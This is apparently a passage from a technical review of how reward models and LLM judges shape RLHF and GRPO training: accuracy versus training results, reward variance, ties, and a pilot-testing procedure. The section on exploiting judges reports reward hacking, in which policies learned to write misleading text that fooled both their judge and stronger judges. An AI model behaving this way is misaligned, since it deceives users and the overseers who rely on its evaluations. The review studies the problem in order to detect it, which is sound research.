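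The paper also describes the computation needed to compare all pairs as growing in proportion to $m \log m$, although its own formula grows with the square of $m$, as *IRPM* notes. A sorting algorithm could achieve $m \log m$, ranking eight answers with at most 17 comparisons. But sorting relies on consistent verdicts, so one error can misplace several answers, and it makes too few comparisons to reveal most cycles.

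For one pass through 7,500 prompts with eight samples each, comparing every pair of samples would take 210,000 judge calls, and comparing each sample with eight anchors would take 480,000. Collecting eight votes per comparison raises these totals to 1.68 million and 3.84 million. At the earlier estimate of $62,500 per million verdicts from a commercial reasoning judge, 3.84 million verdicts would cost $240,000, which is a strong reason to use a small judge that runs on the developer's own hardware.

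Training times differed much less than the number of calls did. Wang and colleagues report 8.2 hours with the scalar model, 10.5 with token probabilities, 13.2 with all pairs and 10.6 with anchors. With eight votes, the last two took 15.2 and 11.8 hours. They ran eight copies of the judge in parallel and judged answers while the policy was training. As a result, much of the judging added no waiting time. Without spare processors, training time would probably follow the number of calls more closely.

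## Testing whether higher accuracy trains better models

In *RRC*, the same judge produced better or worse policies depending on how its verdicts became rewards, so accuracy alone can't determine how well an evaluator trains a model. Accuracy could still help researchers choose between evaluators, but the strongest evidence for this comes from best-of-N selection, which involves no training.

### Accuracy as a guide to selection

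Malik and colleagues had one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks of maths, code, instruction following, factual recall, reasoning and chat. For each of 113 reward models, they then calculated how well the language model would have scored if that reward model had picked its answer to each prompt. These scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' averages on RewardBench 2.

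Even with a correlation this high across a wide range of models, the higher-scoring of two models with similar scores may select worse. If both scores are normally distributed, a reward model that leads another by one standard deviation on RewardBench 2 also selects better about 89% of the time. With a lead of a quarter of a standard deviation, this falls to 62%.

Factuality had the highest correlation, and Math predicted selection on maths and code well. Focus and Ties correlated less, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the seven benchmarks not testing those skills directly. Much of the scalar models' lead over prompted judges on the leaderboard comes from Focus, so that part of the lead is a weak predictor of selection on these tasks.

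The 0.87 correlation probably describes scalar models. Malik and colleagues evaluated both existing reward models and ones they had trained themselves, and the ones they trained were all scalar. A single correlation across all these models could hide a different relationship among the judges. It also can't establish that a judge and a scalar model with equal benchmark scores would select responses equally well.

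In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two prompted judges choose among 4 to 40 answers to medical and scientific questions. The chosen answers beat a single sampled answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 points with 40. But two judges are too few to test whether more accurate judges choose better answers.

### Training with 17 reward models

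Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that was common in RLHF before GRPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

The worst reward models produced worse policies. *PrivacyAlign* reports a similar result for judges, where one with near-chance accuracy failed as a reward and a trained one worked. But among reward models that matched the policy in origin, all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 trained a policy to roughly the level of the DPO version, so accuracy made little difference within that range.

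For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint over several training settings, which may have flattened the curve. A reward model that improved the policy and then ruined it would look as good as one that never harmed it. The plateau also ends well below the leaderboard's top score of 84.1, so the results don't show whether the top-scoring models would train better policies.

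A mismatch between the reward model and the policy's training hurt results more than a lower benchmark score did. Results dropped when the reward model came from Llama Instruct and the policy from Tulu, although both descend from the same Llama base model. They also dropped when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's preference data while PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection. Some of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench 2 hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the top model.

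Benchmark scores still correlated with performance in best-of-16 selection for these reward models. The results probably differ because selection uses a fixed set of answers, whereas training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. An error that has little effect on the choice among 16 ordinary answers can dominate the policy's outputs after thousands of updates.

The PPO test probably included no generative judges. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the policy's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and they describe them by base model, preference data and training settings. Both details fit scalar models that they trained themselves. The test is therefore evidence that, among scalar models above a minimum accuracy, accuracy is a poor guide to which will train a better policy, but it can't rank the families.

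### How an accurate reward can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends on which of two answers has the higher reward. The speed of training also depends on how far apart the rewards are, for the answers that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance:

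$$V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(r(y) - \mu)^2\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $y$ an answer sampled from it and $\mu$ the average reward of such answers.

Consider a simplified policy with one adjustable number for each possible answer, which sets that answer's probability. Training for a higher average reward changes the number for answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,[r(y) - \mu]$$

If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, the bracket is close to zero for each of them. An unlikely answer may have a very different reward, but its small probability $\pi(y)$ keeps its rate small. The squares of these rates sum to at most the variance $V$, so when $V$ is low, the average reward changes slowly in every direction the policy could move.

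Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives are also small in a flat region, so the slope can't become steep just beyond it. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, other things being equal. If the variance is a thousand times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the reward, because a policy that hardly changes can't get much better by any measure.

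A small example shows how a less accurate reward model can win. The policy has three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Reward from the accurate model | Reward from the rough model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.3 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly. The rough model puts C above B, so its accuracy is 67%. But its reward variance is 0.086, compared with 0.00022 for the accurate model.

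With the accurate model, the number for answer A rises at a rate of $0.2 \times 0.024 = 0.0048$. With the rough model, the rate is $0.2 \times 0.56 = 0.112$. The rough model also wrongly pushes B down harder than C, but the gain from A outweighs this error. At the start of training, the average true quality rises about seven times faster with the rough model.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for simplified policies of this kind, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. They also prove that which of two reward models trains better can depend on the policy, because the same model may give clearly different scores to one policy's usual answers and nearly equal scores to another's. This might explain why origin mattered so much in the PPO runs, though lower accuracy on the policy's own answers would have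 the same effect.

### What changes when GRPO rescales the rewards

Multiplying the accurate model's rewards by 20 would multiply their variance by 400 and put the model ahead on variance. Razin and colleagues therefore put reward models on a common scale before comparing variances. GRPO goes further and divides the rewards in each group of answers by that group's standard deviation.

Rescaling reverses the result in the example. The accurate model's rewards equal 0.48 plus 0.04 times the true quality, so rescaling them gives the same advantages as using the true quality itself. With very large groups, true quality now rises about 2.7 times faster with the accurate model than with the rough one. The theorem concerns the exact slope of the average reward before rescaling, so its proof doesn't carry over directly to GRPO.

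Noise in the rewards brings part of the problem back. Suppose each reward has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. This barely affects the rough model, whose rewards differ by much more. But the accurate model's rewards now have a standard deviation of about 0.052, compared with 0.015 from quality alone. GRPO divides by 0.052, so most of each update is noise, and the rough model is again ahead, by about 28%.

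Exact ties also remain ties after the rescaling. Razin and colleagues report that their predictions held in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and with algorithms that estimate the slope from samples, including GRPO. Under GRPO, noise and ties may explain more of the effect than the flat slope in the theorem. Ties mainly affect judges that give coarse ratings, while noise is the greater risk with scalar models.

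### Ratings that trained better without being more accurate

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested fineness and accuracy together. Each of their medical and scientific questions comes with a list of weighted criteria, and a judge checks an answer against one criterion at a time. The judge outputs true or false in one version and a rating from 0 to 10 in the other. With five equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow six different rewards and ratings allow 51.

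The experiment used GRPO to train two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with eight answers per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on two medical and two scientific test sets.

Zhang and colleagues use two measures of ties. The first is the share of answer pairs in a group that have identical rewards, averaged over groups. The second is the share of groups in which all the answers have the same reward. Their example is a group with rewards of 0.8 six times, 0.6 once and 0 once. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and the six equal ones form 15 tied pairs, so the tie rate is

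$$\frac{15}{28} \approx 53.6\%$$

The group doesn't count towards the second measure, because its rewards are not all equal. GRPO can learn from it, but only that two answers are worse than the rest. The six tied answers each have an advantage of 0.47, while the other two have −0.28 and −2.56. A judge can therefore have a high pairwise tie rate even when every group gives GRPO something to learn from, so the two measures should be reported together.

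Ratings lowered the pairwise tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and lowered the share of uniform groups in seven. The policies trained on ratings had the higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge.

Ratings were not consistently more accurate than true-or-false verdicts, however. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. Ratings helped training most when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, but they made that judge less accurate in all four of its settings. Ratings made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more accurate in three of four settings, but the policies trained on them won only three of eight comparisons.

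This is the clearest case here of accuracy and training results diverging, but the differences are small. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings led by an average of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 11 of the 16 comparisons, the gap is smaller than the expected standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. The largest gap, 0.589 against 0.557, is about twice that standard deviation. If each comparison were a fair coin flip, a given side would win at least 10 of 16 about 23% of the time. The comparisons also aren't independent, because each trained policy was evaluated on two tests.

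Other changes to the judge moved accuracy and training results in the same direction. Checking all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and the resulting policies won only six of 16 comparisons. Having the judge give its verdict before its explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and the highest accuracy in five of eight. Only one of the study's three design choices showed a conflict between accuracy and training results, so it makes sense to treat accuracy as a relevant but incomplete guide to those results.

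### A scalar model with a higher score and worse results

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) needed an evaluator to label answers from 30 language models for preference data. They compared candidates on RewardBench 2, where the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.9 and the prompted judge Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 74.4. They chose the judge despite its lower score because, in early experiments, the scalar model's labels produced significantly worse fine-tuned models.

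One possible reason is that the scalar model's lead comes mostly from domains other than Factuality, the domain that correlated best with selection in the test by Malik and colleagues. Focus (98.3 against 79.2) and precise instruction following (65.6 against 36.9) account for five-sixths of the lead. On Factuality, the judge was slightly ahead, at 85.1 against 84.4. Giving Factuality more weight in the average would have narrowed the gap.

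Low reward variance doesn't directly explain the result, because Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned with DPO, whose loss uses only which answer in a pair won, not the size of the gap. A mismatch in origin between policy and evaluator isn't a convincing explanation either, since the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the Qwen judge is less closely related to it than a reward model built on Llama.

This case deserves limited weight. Melikidze and colleagues report it in one sentence, without scores for the models trained on the scalar labels, and it involves only one model from each family. It also concerns labels for a fixed set of answers, not rewards in reinforcement learning. Still, it shows that a nine-point lead on RewardBench 2 does not guarantee a better trained model, even when training uses only the order of the answers.

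### Policies that learn to exploit the judge

All of these tests assume that a higher final score means a better policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a case where that assumption failed. Liu, Yu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference judge and treated its scores as ground truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, used those judges as rewards in GRPO, and had the reference judge grade the resulting policies.

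Some of the small judges output a score directly, while others reasoned first. All of them supplied an expected score computed from token probabilities. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on held-out answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement | Policy's score from the reference judge after long training |
|---|---|---|
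| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, first trained on the reference judge's analyses | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, first trained on the reference judge's analyses | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge did not predict how well the policies trained with it scored. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference less often than the 14-billion-parameter judges that didn't reason, yet its policies scored much higher. A reasoning judge trained without the reference judge's analyses agreed with the reference as often as the 4-billion-parameter judge did, but failed to train good policies.

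In the runs marked "Low", the policy's reward from its own judge kept rising towards the maximum while the reference judge's score fell. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. Larger judges without reasoning delayed it but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy did not prevent it either.

The runs marked "High" also failed. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had learned to write text that misled the judge instead of helping the user. The text also misled the reference judge, even after changes to that judge's prompt. GPT-4.1 preferred one such policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard.

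Policies therefore exploited both kinds of judge, but the exploits learned from a reasoning judge also worked on stronger judges, which made them harder to notice. In a smaller experiment with pairwise judges, the reasoning judge matched the reference on 94.8% of pairs and the one without reasoning on 90.0%. The policy trained with the more accurate judge again scored well by giving misleading answers.

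Liu and colleagues trained no scalar reward models, but they note that the pattern without reasoning resembles what earlier researchers saw with reward models. A benchmark of ordinary answers can't measure this weakness, because nobody wrote those answers to fool the evaluator. The finding also weakens other studies that use a language model for the final grade. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, the same model that these policies misled. The policies Zhang and colleagues trained may not have learned anything similar, but the test scores alone can't rule it out.

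### A pilot on the policy's own answers

Someone choosing an evaluator can check much of this before training with a few hundred prompts. The prompts should come from the planned training set, and the policy should write the answers at the temperature and group size that training will use. With 200 prompts and eight answers each, every candidate evaluator scores 1,600 answers. The scores must go through the same conversion as in training, because the conversion determines the final spread of scores and which answers tie.

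A team can check the order of the evaluators by taking one random pair of answers for each prompt and having people label it, or by using known correct answers where they exist. Labellers should be allowed to call a pair equal. If 150 pairs have a clear winner, the share that an evaluator ranks correctly has a standard error of nearly four points. If two evaluators disagree on 30% of those pairs, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a lead of three or four points is no reason to prefer one.

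The pairs that people called equal help with the second check, the spread. Compute

$$R = \frac{\text{average score gap on pairs with a clear winner}}{\text{average score gap on equal pairs}}$$

The ratio has no unit, so it allows a comparison between a scalar model and a judge. If $R$ is close to 1, the evaluator separates equal answers as strongly as unequal ones, and GRPO would mostly amplify something other than quality. Checking whether the higher score usually goes to the longer answer may identify the cause. For a judge that samples its output, scoring the answers a second time also shows how much of the spread is random. (If an evaluator gives every equal pair the same score, $R$ is infinite, and its tie rate on the other pairs is the figure to look at.)

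The third check is the tie rate, in both forms that Zhang and colleagues use. Using averaged or expected ratings can lower it, but fewer ties are an improvement only if the new distinctions are correct.

Figures from Melikidze and colleagues show why. With whole-number ratings, their judge scored the preferred answer higher on 75.4% of pairs and tied on 14.7%. Expected ratings removed the ties but raised the first figure only to 76.7%. If these are shares of all pairs, the judge scored the preferred answer lower on 9.9% of pairs with whole-number ratings and on 23.3% with expected ratings. Half credit for ties would then put whole-number ratings six points ahead on this data, although expected ratings did better on RewardBench 2. The pilot should therefore measure order again after any change that removes ties.

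If an evaluator ranks answers well but often produces ties, converting its outputs into rewards differently may be enough to fix the problem. No conversion will help an evaluator that ranks answers near chance, even if its scores are widely separated. If two candidates pass all three checks, a short training run with each is a better way to choose between them than their leaderboard positions.

The pilot covers only the policy before training, so it has to be repeated on later checkpoints, and a person should read some of the highest-scoring answers each time. A second language model is not an adequate substitute for that reader, because GPT-4.1 accepted answers that had been optimised against a much smaller judge. With the reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues, the reference score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps before it shot up, so a trial of a few hundred steps could have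 ended before the exploit became obvious.
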